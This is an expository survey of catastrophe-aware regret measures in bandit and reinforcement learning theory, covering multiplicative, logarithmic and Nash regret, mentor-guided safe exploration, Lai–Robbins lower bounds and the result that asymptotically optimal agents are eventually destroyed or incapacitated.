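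If a mentor is perfectly safe and a learner has a hazard of 0.0001 in each of 100 rounds, the gap between the sums is 0.01 and the gap between the products is 0.00995, so the bound is almost exact. With per-round hazards of 10% and 20%, the gaps are 10 and 0.00003. The bound still holds but is uninformative, since two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. This example also shows that the converse of the lemma is false, because the products are nearly equal but the sums are far apart.

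The condition that one policy is at least as safe in every round is necessary. Over two rounds, one policy might have payoffs of 0.5 and 0.5, and a second policy 1 and 0. Both sums are 1, but the products are 0.25 and 0. The second policy is safer in round 1, and in the sum that advantage cancels its certain death in round 2. If the first policy's round 2 payoff falls to 0.49, its sum is 0.99, lower than the second policy's, but its product is 0.245, still higher than the second policy's 0.

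A learner will often be safer than its mentor in some rounds and less safe in others, particularly if the mentor makes mistakes. Plaut and colleagues handle this by replacing the learner's payoff in each round with the smaller of the learner's and the mentor's. The replacement can only lower the learner's product, and the mentor is now at least as safe in every round, so the lemma applies. With $m_t$ for the mentor's payoff and $b_t$ for the learner's, the result is

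$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \prod_{t=1}^{T} b_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(m_t - b_t,\, 0).$$

The right-hand side adds up the learner's shortfalls, ignoring rounds in which the learner beat the mentor. In the two-round example, if the even policy is the mentor's, the only shortfall is 0.5 in round 2, and the gap between the products, 0.25, is within the bound. Limiting how often the learner falls short, and by how much, is therefore enough to control the multiplicative regret. The same total also bounds the additive regret, which equals the total minus the learner's gains in the rounds where it did better.

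### The case for the sum

The sum looks absurd in the severed artery example because it counts what happens after the patient dies. But if the run continues after a harm, counting the later rounds is correct.

The same conflict arises if the 100 cuts are replaced with 100 criminal cases. One sentencing program always gives a discriminatory sentence in case 40 and never in any other. Another has a 2% chance of doing so in every case. The first program gives one discriminatory sentence per 100 cases, while the second gives two on average. The second still has the higher survival product, 0.133 against 0, because it sometimes gets through all 100 cases without a discriminatory sentence. But it is hard to see why anyone would choose a program that gives twice as many discriminatory sentences on average.

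Plaut and colleagues read additive regret in such cases as total irreversible damage, and they want that total to tend to zero here too. An average regret of 0.01 per case over 10,000 cases would mean about 100 more discriminatory sentences than the mentor would have given.

However, an expected total doesn't show how damage is distributed across runs. A policy that does 5 units of damage in every run has the same expected total as one that does 50 units in a tenth of its runs and none in the rest. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, limit the damage in each run instead. In their model, each step causes either one unit of damage or none, the run continues afterwards, and the total must stay within a fixed budget with probability 1. A budget of 5 rules out the second policy. A budget of 0 permits no damage, which is the same as requiring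 a survival product of exactly 1.

A learner with a damage budget has to remember how much of it is left. Castellano and colleagues give a small example where going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the run safely. The best policy goes left until the budget runs out and then goes right. Because a policy that depends only on the current position can't do this, they add the remaining budget to the state. They then calculate the smallest budget that makes each action safe, given the worst sequence of events that could follow it.

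This calculation ignores how unlikely the worst sequence is. If every sentence has some chance of being discriminatory, however small, then the worst case over 100 cases is 100 discriminatory sentences, and the court can't guarantee that it will stay within any smaller budget. It can still reduce the expected number of discriminatory sentences.

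## Why no-regret algorithms can be almost sure to cause a catastrophe

In additive regret, a fatal cut adds at most 1 to the total, the same as showing a visitor the wrong headline. An algorithm's regret per round can therefore tend to zero while its chance of causing a catastrophe tends to one. Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm's total hazard grows, and that total often has to grow without limit when the algorithm learns by trial and error.

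### What a fatal error costs

In the standard protocol, the run continues after a fatal error, and the learner can earn full payoffs in every later round. The comparison policy receives the same inputs as the learner, so if the learner's cut leaves the patient bleeding, the comparison policy also gets a bleeding patient in the next round, although it would never have made that cut. This is why Plaut and colleagues, in their work on MDPs, describe catastrophe as impossible in the standard model. Over a million rounds, one fatal error adds at most 0.000001 to the regret per round.

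The standard protocol even lets the learner benefit from its own fatal error, because the run continues afterwards. Suppose a driverless delivery van can take route A, which has a 1% chance of a fatal crash on each trip, or route B, which has none. The van takes route A until it crashes and route B from then on. It crashes at most once, so its regret against always taking route B is at most 1, however many trips it makes. That regret is excellent by the usual standard, but the chance that the van completes its first 1,000 trips without a crash is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

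### From total hazard to survival

When the payoffs are survival probabilities and the comparison policy is perfectly safe, the additive regret equals the total hazard $H$. "No-regret" then means only that $H/T$ tends to zero, so $H$ itself may stay bounded or grow without limit. If it grows without limit, the probability of never suffering a catastrophe tends to zero, because the survival product is at most $e^{-H}$.

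| Total hazard | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Average per round | Survival product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.001 | 0.000000001 | about 0.999 |
| Constant, 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | at most 0.368 |
| $\ln T$ | 13.8 | 0.000014 | at most 0.000001 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 1,000 | 0.001 | at most $e^{-1000}$ |

All four rows satisfy the no-regret condition. In the last one, an average hazard of one in a thousand leaves a survival probability with 434 zeros after the decimal point. Logarithmic growth, which bandit theorists regard as the best one can hope for, reduces survival much more slowly. If the total hazard is $c \ln T$, the survival probability is at most $T^{-c}$, which still tends to zero as $T$ grows. With $c = 0.1$, this bound is about 0.25 after a million rounds.

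A $\sqrt{T}$ regret bound doesn't show that a particular no-regret algorithm will fail, because it is only an upper bound and the true total hazard might be zero. Proving that a catastrophe is almost sure requires a lower bound showing that the total hazard diverges, by the criterion for infinite products.

For a catastrophe to be almost sure, the total risk also has to diverge in almost every run. A diverging expected total isn't enough, because an algorithm that takes risks in only half of its runs avoids catastrophe at least half the time.

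### Why a bandit algorithm can't give up on a bad arm

With bandit feedback there is such a lower bound. Suppose each arm pays a reward of 0 or 1, say for a click, and each pull of a certain inferior arm also carries a fixed hazard $q$ of catastrophe that the rewards don't reveal. To count the pulls, let the run continue after a catastrophe, as in the standard protocol. If the algorithm pulls that arm $N$ times, it avoids catastrophe on all of those pulls with probability $(1-q)^N$. We therefore need to know whether $N$ has to grow.

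If an algorithm has sublinear regret on every problem of this kind, the number of times it pulls the inferior arm, $N$, grows without limit with probability 1, so the chance of survival tends to zero. Suppose that, on one problem, the algorithm had a positive chance of pulling the inferior arm only five times, however long the run. If we change the problem so that this arm is the best one, it can still produce any five rewards that it could have produced before, though perhaps with a lower probability. So there is a positive chance that the algorithm gets the same data, acts in the same way and never pulls the best arm again. Its regret on the changed problem then grows in proportion to $T$, which contradicts the assumption of sublinear regret. The same argument works for any other fixed number of pulls.

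The argument assumes that every arm's reward probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so no finite run of rewards can rule anything out. It also assumes that the inferior arm is the dangerous one. If the arm with the best rewards were dangerous, the algorithm would pull it in almost every round.

In UCB, the repeated pulls come from the bonus. The version called UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced, picks the arm with the highest value of

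$$\text{average reward} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the round and $n$ is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. While an arm goes unused, $n$ stays fixed and $\ln t$ keeps growing, so the bonus eventually outweighs any gap in the averages. Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, prove that in almost every run, the number of pulls of an inferior arm divided by $\ln T$ tends to $2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between its mean reward and the best arm's. With a gap of 0.1, that is $200 \ln T$. After a million rounds, UCB1 still returns to the inferior arm about once every 5,000 rounds.

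They prove the same limit for Thompson sampling when rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. This algorithm draws a mean for each arm from its current posterior distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. It has no explicit exploration bonus, but the posterior for a rarely pulled arm always retains some uncertainty.

Epsilon-greedy explores deliberately, here by picking an arm at random with probability $c/t$ in round $t$. With two arms, the chance of a random pull of the inferior one is $c/(2t)$. Because $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1T$ grows like $\ln T$, the expected number of these pulls is about $\frac{c}{2}\ln T$. The random picks don't depend on earlier events, so the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the factors $1 - qc/(2t)$, where $q$ is the chance that a pull of the inferior arm causes a catastrophe. This product shrinks roughly like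 $T^{-qc/2}$.

The constant $c$ can be large. To guarantee logarithmic regret with two arms and a gap of 0.1, Auer and colleagues need an exploration rate of about $1000/t$, so the algorithm chooses entirely at random for the first 1,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, it randomly pulls the inferior arm about 3,950 times. If each of those pulls has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of avoiding one throughout is below $10^{-17}$.

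A designer could make the exploration rate fall faster, for instance as $1/t^2$. The expected number of random pulls of the worse arm then stays below 1 forever. But the learner can get stuck on that arm, as a purely greedy rule can, so its expected regret is linear.

*Minimal-Exploration Allocation Policies* (Cowan and Katehakis, 2015) studies a rule that pulls any arm with fewer than $g(t)$ pulls by round $t$ and otherwise pulls the arm with the best average. The rule still has no regret however slowly $g$ grows, provided that $g$ has no upper limit. In almost every run, the algorithm eventually pulls each inferior arm only when $g$ requires it. With $g(t) = \ln \ln t$, $g$ requires only three pulls of each arm in the first million rounds. If each pull of an inferior arm carried a 1% chance of catastrophe, the learner would survive three such pulls with probability 0.97.

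Three pulls aren't enough to distinguish a reward probability of 0.6 from one of 0.5, so a learner that explores this little may spend a very long time on the wrong arm before the limit applies. Cowan and Katehakis mostly advise against using these rules, because the slow growth sets in only on impractically long timescales. A catastrophe is still almost sure in the limit, but the example shows that we can infer little from the limit alone about a run of a given length.

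### How many pulls an efficient algorithm needs

A classic theorem gives the number of pulls for algorithms that do well on every problem. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how quickly data from one distribution become distinguishable from data from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is the average of $\ln \frac{P(X)}{Q(X)}$ when $X$ comes from $P$. If $P$ and $Q$ pay 1 with probabilities $p$ and $r$ and otherwise 0, this works out as

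$$\mathrm{KL}(p, r) = p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}.$$

For $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.6$ the divergence is about 0.0204.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, consider algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, even $T^{0.01}$, on every problem of a given type. They prove that, for large $T$, such an algorithm has to pull each inferior arm at least about

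$$\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{inferior arm}, \text{best arm})}$$

times.

The idea is again to compare two problems, one in which the arm that looks inferior is inferior and one in which it is slightly better than the other arm. After $n$ pulls, the chance that a better arm would have produced such disappointing data is roughly $e^{-n \cdot \mathrm{KL}}$. If the learner wrongly gives up on the arm, it loses an amount proportional to $T$. To keep the expected loss small, it must reduce the chance of this mistake to about $1/T$, which takes $\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ pulls. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) gives a short modern proof along these lines. The same reasoning applies to algorithms that achieve only $\sqrt{T}$ regret on every problem. They can tolerate an error probability of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, so they need about half as many pulls.

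Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and each pull of the second has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million rounds, the formula gives $13.8/0.0204$, or about 677 pulls of the dangerous arm. Each of these pulls lowers the expected reward by 0.1.

| Rounds | Pulls of the dangerous arm | Regret per round | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 451 | 0.0045 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 677 | 0.00007 | 0.001 |
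| 1,000,000,000 | 1,015 | 0.0000001 | 0.00004 |

As the run gets longer, the algorithm scores better by the usual measure, but its survival probability falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$. These figures are for an algorithm that explores as little as the theorem allows. By Fan and Glynn's limit, UCB1 would pull the dangerous arm about 2,760 times in a million rounds and survive with probability around one in a trillion.

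The formula holds only in the limit and can be far off in a finite run. In simulations with two arms, *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) found that the formula matched the regret of UCB only when the gap between the arms was large. With means of 0.6 and 0.599, the formula gives 6.6 million pulls in a run of a million rounds, which is impossible. The learner actually pulls each arm about half the time, because it can hardly tell them apart. Its regret is only about 500, because the rewards are almost equal, but it has pulled the dangerous arm about 500,000 times.

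Theorists often state the Lai–Robbins theorem in terms of the expected number of pulls, but that version doesn't imply that a catastrophe is almost sure. An algorithm might never pull the dangerous arm in 99% of its runs and pull it $100\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ times in the rest. Its average number of pulls would satisfy the theorem, but it would survive with probability at least 0.99. This concern is realistic, since Fan and Glynn point out that algorithms tuned for low expected regret have a substantial chance of very large regret.

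Lai and Robbins proved a stronger statement that rules this out. *Asymptotically Optimal Algorithms for Budgeted Multiple Play Bandits* (Luedtke, Kaufmann and Chambaz, 2016) gives a general form of it. For any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the algorithm pulls an inferior arm fewer than $(1-\delta)\ln T/\mathrm{KL}$ times tends to zero. The probability of survival is therefore at most this probability plus $(1-q)^{(1-\delta)\ln T/\mathrm{KL}}$, which also tends to zero.

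Extra information in each round sometimes removes the need for these pulls. For example, if one treatment is better for some patients and another is better for the rest, a learner that always chooses the apparently better treatment still collects data on both. *A Note on Performance Limitations in Bandit Problems with Side Information* shows that without this kind of variety ("persistent excitation"), the expected number of wrong choices grows as fast as in the original Lai–Robbins problem.

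### Learning from full feedback

A learner that finds out the correct action after every round doesn't have to try the wrong ones. Suppose it starts with 1,000 candidate policies, one of which always picks the correct action. In each round it follows the majority of the remaining candidates and then discards those that were wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long it runs.

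For infinite sets of policies, the corresponding number is the Littlestone dimension $d$, the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the set is always correct. Nick Littlestone published this result in 1988, and Plaut and colleagues use it as a building block for their own algorithms.

A mistake bound translates directly into a bound on survival. If correct actions are safe and each mistake has a hazard of at most $q$, then

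$$S \ge (1-q)^d$$

for every horizon. With nine mistakes at a hazard of 1%, survival is at least 0.91, whether the run lasts a thousand rounds or a billion. In the bandit example, survival tended to zero at the same hazard per error.

But the bound doesn't tend to 1 over time either, because an adversary can force all $d$ mistakes. With a hazard of 50% per mistake, nine mistakes leave a survival probability of 0.002, and if every mistake is fatal, the first one ends the run. Getting closer to 1 requires making the mistakes less dangerous. For a survival probability of 0.99 with nine mistakes, the hazard of each has to be about 0.001.

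Some simple sets of policies have no finite mistake bound. Suppose the correct action is to cut if and only if a sensor reading between 0 and 1 lies below an unknown threshold. An adversary can always choose a reading in the interval where the threshold might still be, and then declare the learner's answer wrong. If the adversary must instead draw each reading from a distribution that isn't too concentrated, the expected number of mistakes grows at most like $\ln T$. Because this bound grows with $T$, it doesn't give a positive lower bound on the probability of survival that holds for all horizons. It also doesn't prove that the learner fails, since the learner might make fewer mistakes than the bound allows.

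Even with full feedback, an algorithm has to act on what it learns quickly. Suppose Hedge chooses between two policies, one with a loss of 0 in every round and the other with a loss of 1. The first round shows which is better. But the learning rate that Hedge uses for its $\sqrt{T}$ guarantee is only about 0.0012 for two policies and a million rounds, so the weight of the bad policy falls slowly, and Hedge follows it about 589 times. If each of those rounds has a hazard of 1%, the probability of survival is about 0.003. With a learning rate of 0.5, Hedge would follow the bad policy fewer than two times on average and survive with probability 0.98.

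The slow rate protects Hedge on sequences where a policy that has done badly so far does well later. A learner that drops policies too fast can have large regret on those sequences. This protection is unnecessary when one policy is known to be right every time.

### Agents that could face any environment

The bandit argument also applies to much more general environments. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that picks an action at each step and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can be any process whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Its responses may depend on the whole history, and it never resets.

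They examine a standard called asymptotic optimality. The value of a policy at a given step is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero with probability 1. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average gap to tend to zero.

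Both values are calculated from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap therefore meets the standard, because no policy could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues stress that this requirement is much weaker than sublinear regret measured from the beginning, which makes its danger more surprising.

Their theorem makes one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", which is that the agent never gets into a position where it can expect nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some point, the agent never has a recognizable opportunity to bring the event about with more than some fixed probability.

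If the event is the agent's destruction, then either the agent is eventually destroyed or it reaches a position where none of its actions has a real chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, since an agent that acts in the real world and can't even damage itself must have lost most of its abilities.

The main lemma in the proof is that an asymptotically optimal agent follows a plan infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances to do so. Suppose the agent had infinitely many chances to follow some plan but did so only ten times. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one except that the plan's eleventh use brings maximal reward forever. The agent never uses the plan an eleventh time, so it behaves the same in both environments. In the second one, the best achievable value is 1 at every opportunity to complete the plan, while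 the agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap doesn't tend to zero, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal. Now suppose that some plan has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent whenever a certain situation arises, and that the situation keeps arising. By the lemma, the agent keeps trying the plan, and it survives $n$ separate attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero.

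The conclusion is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The agent either causes the event or stops having regular access to it, where "regular" means in a positive fraction of all steps.

The theorem gives no timescale, and it applies only to agents that are asymptotically optimal, which is a very demanding standard. An agent that doesn't meet it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple Bayesian agent that chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a risky action with a reward of 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of one half that the date will never come. At first, trying the risky action has a value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another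 try then has a value of at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. It may miss much higher rewards, but Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, just as it was reasonable for one of them, who wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, never to test the idea.

Plaut and colleagues object to the standard because it doesn't penalize an agent for falling into a trap. The argument behind the lemma doesn't apply to their own standard, which compares the agent with a mentor. An agent that has to match the best possible policy can't ignore an untried action, since it might lead to Heaven. But an agent that only has to match the mentor loses nothing by ignoring an action the mentor never takes.

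Cohen and colleagues propose a similar remedy. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. They prove that this probability tends to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. They tested it in a small grid world with traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7% of steps.

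Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the proof doesn't cover the steps in which Mentee chooses its own actions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalize badly from what it has learned and destroy itself in one of those steps.

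## Ways to define regret for a product, and what each one guarantees

Researchers have used four definitions of regret based on the product of the payoffs. They differ in whether they take a logarithm or a root of the product, and in whether they average over runs before or after multiplying. Over 10,000 rounds against a perfectly safe comparison policy, a regret of 0.001 guarantees a survival probability of 0.999 under two of the definitions and almost nothing under the other two.

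### The difference between two products

Let $M$ be the comparison policy's survival product in a run and $S$ the learner's. In their ICML paper, Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference, and they bound its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}[M - S] = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)\right],$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Since $\mathbb{E}[S]$ is the learner's probability of survival, a bound on this multiplicative regret is easy to interpret. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.98 and the regret is at most 0.01, the learner survives with probability at least 0.97. This holds even if some actions are certain to be fatal.

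Low regret relative to a mentor guarantees little if the mentor is unlikely to survive. A mentor with a 0.0001 chance of dying each round survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.905, but 100,000 rounds with probability 0.00005. At the longer horizon, a learner that always dies has a regret of only 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues note that their bounds come with rates, so they still limit how quickly the learner becomes unsafe. In this example, a regret of at most 0.02 at 1,000 rounds would guarantee a survival probability of at least 0.885.

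Like additive regret, this measure can also be small for a learner that gets itself into situations where even the mentor would probably fail.

### The difference between two logarithms

In their later work on MDPs, Plaut and colleagues use the expected log regret,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log M - \log S],$$

to match earlier work on products. The logarithm turns each product into a sum over rounds, and the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio $M/S$. This keeps the measure informative near zero. If the mentor survives with probability one in a million and the learner with probability one in a billion, the multiplicative regret is below 0.000001, but the log regret is $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9.

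If the log regret in a run is at most $r$, then $S \ge e^{-r}M$. For a bound on the expected log regret, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[S] \ge e^{-r}\, e^{\mathbb{E}[\log M]}.$$

With a perfectly safe mentor, the learner survives with probability at least $e^{-r}$. Log regret is then a stricter measure than either multiplicative or additive regret, because in every run

$$1 - S \le H \le -\log S.$$

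The first inequality is the earlier bound from the total hazard $H$, and the second holds because $-\log(1-h) \ge h$ in each round.

A payoff of zero causes trouble, since its logarithm is minus infinity. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume for this measure that every possible payoff is at least some $\mu_0 > 0$, which they call slightly restrictive. It rules out any action that is certain to be fatal, such as severing an artery. The constant also enters their guarantee, where the bound on log regret is $1/\mu_0$ times the bound on additive regret. The factor arises because

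$$\log a - \log b \le \frac{a-b}{b},$$

so a given shortfall in payoff costs more when the learner's payoff $b$ is small. If $\mu_0$ is 0.001, the bound is a thousand times looser. Their main results on MDPs don't need the assumption.

More seriously, expected log regret can rank a less safe policy above a safer one. Suppose the mentor's survival product is 1 on half of the possible input sequences and 0.01 on the rest, so the mentor survives with probability 0.505. A learner whose survival product is 0.4 on every sequence is less safe, but its expected log survival product is −0.92, compared with −2.30 for the mentor. The learner's log regret is therefore −1.39, as if it had outperformed the mentor. Even a learner whose survival product is always 0.1 would have a log regret of zero.

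If the bad half of the sequences were certain to be fatal, the expected logarithm of the mentor's survival product would be minus infinity. Any policy with a fixed positive survival product, even one in a billion, would then rank above the mentor.

The expected logarithm also doesn't reflect how risks combine within a run. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, its expectation depends only on how likely each action is in each round. In the earlier 50-round example, tossing a coin once to choose the action for every round and tossing it again each round therefore have the same expected logarithm, −2.63, although their survival probabilities were 0.503 and 0.077.

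### Kelly's rule and Samuelson's objection

Gamblers and investors have argued about whether to use this logarithm since the 1950s. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, considered a gambler who repeatedly stakes a fraction of their wealth on favourable bets. Each bet multiplies that wealth by some factor, so the final wealth is a product. Kelly's rule is to stake the fraction that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth.

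For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, Kelly's rule is to stake 20% of current wealth each time. Staking everything would maximize expected wealth, which would grow by 20% per bet, but the first loss would ruin the gambler, and the chance of avoiding ruin for 20 bets is 0.00004. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, describes Kelly's rule as maximizing expected wealth, but in this example maximizing expected wealth would mean staking everything.

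Kelly used logarithms not because people value money logarithmically, but because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. In a long enough series of bets, a gambler who follows Kelly's rule almost certainly ends up richer than one who always stakes a different fraction.

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics behind Kelly's rule but rejected the advice to follow it. A strategy that almost certainly ends up ahead can still be worse on average, because the rare runs in which it falls behind may matter more. Whether someone should follow the rule depends on how they value different amounts of wealth, and only a person with logarithmic utility should always follow it.

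The same thing can happen with survival. Suppose a surgical robot can use one of two techniques. With technique A, the probability of surviving each round is 1 or 0.5, with equal chance, depending on the tissue the robot meets. With technique B, it is always 0.72. The expected logarithm per round is −0.347 for A and −0.329 for B, so B is better by Kelly's reasoning. B also has the larger survival product in 59% of runs of 20 rounds and in about 95% of runs of 1,000 rounds. But a patient survives 20 rounds with probability $0.75^{20} = 0.0032$ under A and $0.72^{20} = 0.0014$ under B. Survival is more than twice as likely under A because of the few patients with very little difficult tissue.

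Samuelson's objection is stronger here than in finance. An extra dollar may well matter less to a rich person, which is a reason to take the logarithm of wealth. But a patient either survives or doesn't, and a patient with an even chance of facing a survival probability of 1 or 0.01 has a 0.505 chance of surviving. A hospital might still dislike the gamble if a single draw settled the odds for all its patients, since it could lose nearly all of them at once. That concern is about how deaths are distributed, which doesn't affect any patient's own chance of surviving.

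Maximizing the expected logarithm of survival is nearly the same as maximizing the survival probability when survival is close to 1. If the survival product is equally likely to be 0.98 or 1, its expected logarithm equals that of a fixed product of 0.98995, while the true survival probability is 0.99. With a mentor who is almost always safe, a learner can therefore aim for low log regret without giving up much survival probability.

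### Nash regret

*Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) uses a product of expected payoffs to account for fairness. In its main example, each round is a new patient in a drug trial, each arm is a drug, and the payoff is how well the drug works. The sum of payoffs can be high even if the first patients received useless drugs. The paper therefore scores an algorithm by the geometric mean of the patients' expected payoffs, which economists call Nash social welfare. This mean rises when some benefit moves from a better-off patient to a worse-off one, unless too much is lost in the transfer.

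Nash regret is the best arm's mean payoff $\mu^*$ minus this geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{NR}_T = \mu^* - \sqrt[T]{\mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_1}]\;\mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_2}]\cdots\mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_T}]},$$

where $I_t$ is the arm the algorithm pulls in round $t$ and $\mu_{I_t}$ is that arm's mean payoff. The geometric mean is at most the ordinary average, so Nash regret is at least as large as additive regret per round.

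Barman and colleagues prove that plain UCB has no meaningful Nash regret guarantee. In their counterexample, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 1 with probability $(2e)^{-T}$. UCB's growing bonus makes it pull the bad arm at least $\ln T$ times. Because the rewards are the same in practically every run, these pulls happen in the same rounds, and the expected reward in each of those rounds is at most $e^{-T}$. Multiplying $\ln T$ such factors gives $T^{-T}$, whose $T$-th root is $1/T$, so the Nash regret is at least $1 - 1/T$.

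Their own algorithm, Nash Confidence Bound (NCB), has two phases:

1. It pulls one of the $k$ arms uniformly at random in each of the first $16\sqrt{kT\ln T/\ln k}$ rounds.
2. It then always pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 4\sqrt{\frac{\hat\mu_i \ln T}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average payoff so far and $n_i$ is its number of pulls.

NCB's bonus depends on an arm's average reward, unlike UCB's. An arm whose average reward is near zero gets almost no bonus, so with high probability NCB never pulls a very bad arm again in the second phase.

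The first phase costs little because every arm is equally likely in every round. The expected payoff is then at least $\mu^*/k$, so random exploration multiplies the geometric mean by at least $1/k$ raised to the fraction of rounds it takes up. This fraction tends to zero as $T$ grows. Barman and colleagues also give a version that stops exploring once some arm has earned enough in total, and they prove that its Nash regret is at most of order

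$$\sqrt{\frac{k \log T}{T}}.$$

No algorithm can do better in the worst case than order $\sqrt{k/T}$, since that is already the limit for additive regret per round.

Running an ordinary bandit algorithm on the logarithms of the rewards fails for two reasons, given in *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits* (Sawarni, Pal and Barman, 2023). First, the logarithms of small rewards can be arbitrarily large negative numbers, which can make the usual bounds vacuous. Second, even a bound that isn't vacuous limits only the ratio between the best mean and the geometric mean, whereas Nash regret is the difference between them.

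### What the root hides

A geometric mean close to the best drug's is a good result for patients in a drug trial, but it is nearly useless when the goal is to survive every round. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 in each of 10,000 rounds, the geometric mean is 0.999, and the Nash regret against a perfectly safe arm is 0.001. The probability of surviving every round is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 0.00005. Plaut and colleagues point out that Barman and colleagues' bounds imply that the average chance of catastrophe tends to zero, but not that the total chance does.

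To survive 10,000 rounds with probability 0.99, a learner needs a Nash regret of about one in a million, the same as the average hazard found earlier. The worst-case limit of $\sqrt{k/T}$ is about 0.014 for two arms, ignoring constants, so no bandit algorithm can guarantee a regret close to one in a million.

Taking the $T$-th root can make near-certain catastrophe look like a small loss, as NCB's exploration phase shows. With two arms and a million rounds, the phase lasts about 101,000 rounds. If one arm is perfectly safe and the other is always fatal, random exploration lowers the geometric mean by only about 7%, even though the chance of surviving the phase is $2^{-101000}$, which has more than 30,000 zeros after the decimal point.

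### Improved bounds for Nash regret

UCB works for Nash regret if it explores enough first. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) proposes Welfarist-UCB, which explores for a number of rounds proportional to $k \log T/(\mu^*)^2$, where $\mu^*$ is the best arm's mean, and then runs an ordinary UCB rule. Since $\mu^*$ is unknown, the algorithm uses the observed rewards to determine when to stop exploring. By then UCB's bonuses are small compared with $\mu^*$, so with high probability the rule no longer picks arms whose means are near zero. The resulting bound on Nash regret is of order $\sqrt{k\log T\log k/T}$. It holds even when individual rewards can be negative or unbounded, as with a normal distribution, provided that no arm's mean is negative.

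Anand Krishna and co-authors had earlier also used UCB, but they assumed that every arm's mean is at least of order $\sqrt{k}/T^{1/4}$. This assumption excludes Barman and colleagues' counterexample. In simulations with 50 arms, Welfarist-UCB's Nash regret fell much faster than NCB's.

Welfarist-UCB explores in blocks, pulling each arm once per block in a new random order. With one safe arm and one fatal arm, it therefore pulls the fatal arm in round 1 or round 2 of every run, so its survival probability is 0. Its Nash regret still tends to zero. The fatal arm is equally likely to come up in either round, so the expected payoff in both rounds is 0.5. If the algorithm always tried the fatal arm first, its survival probability would still be 0, but the expected payoff of round 1 would be 0 and the Nash regret would be 1.

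Sarkar and colleagues also replace the geometric mean with the more general power mean,

$$\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\mu_{I_t}]^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the ordinary average, the limit $p \to 0$ gives the geometric mean, and the limit $p \to -\infty$ gives the payoff of the worst round. Strict fairness takes a long time to learn, and for $p < -1$ their bound is informative only once $T$ exceeds about $p^2 k^{|p|}$, which is 2.5 million rounds for ten arms and $p = -5$. A stricter mean also doesn't ensure survival, since a learner whose worst payoff is 0.999 can still face a hazard of 0.001 in every round.

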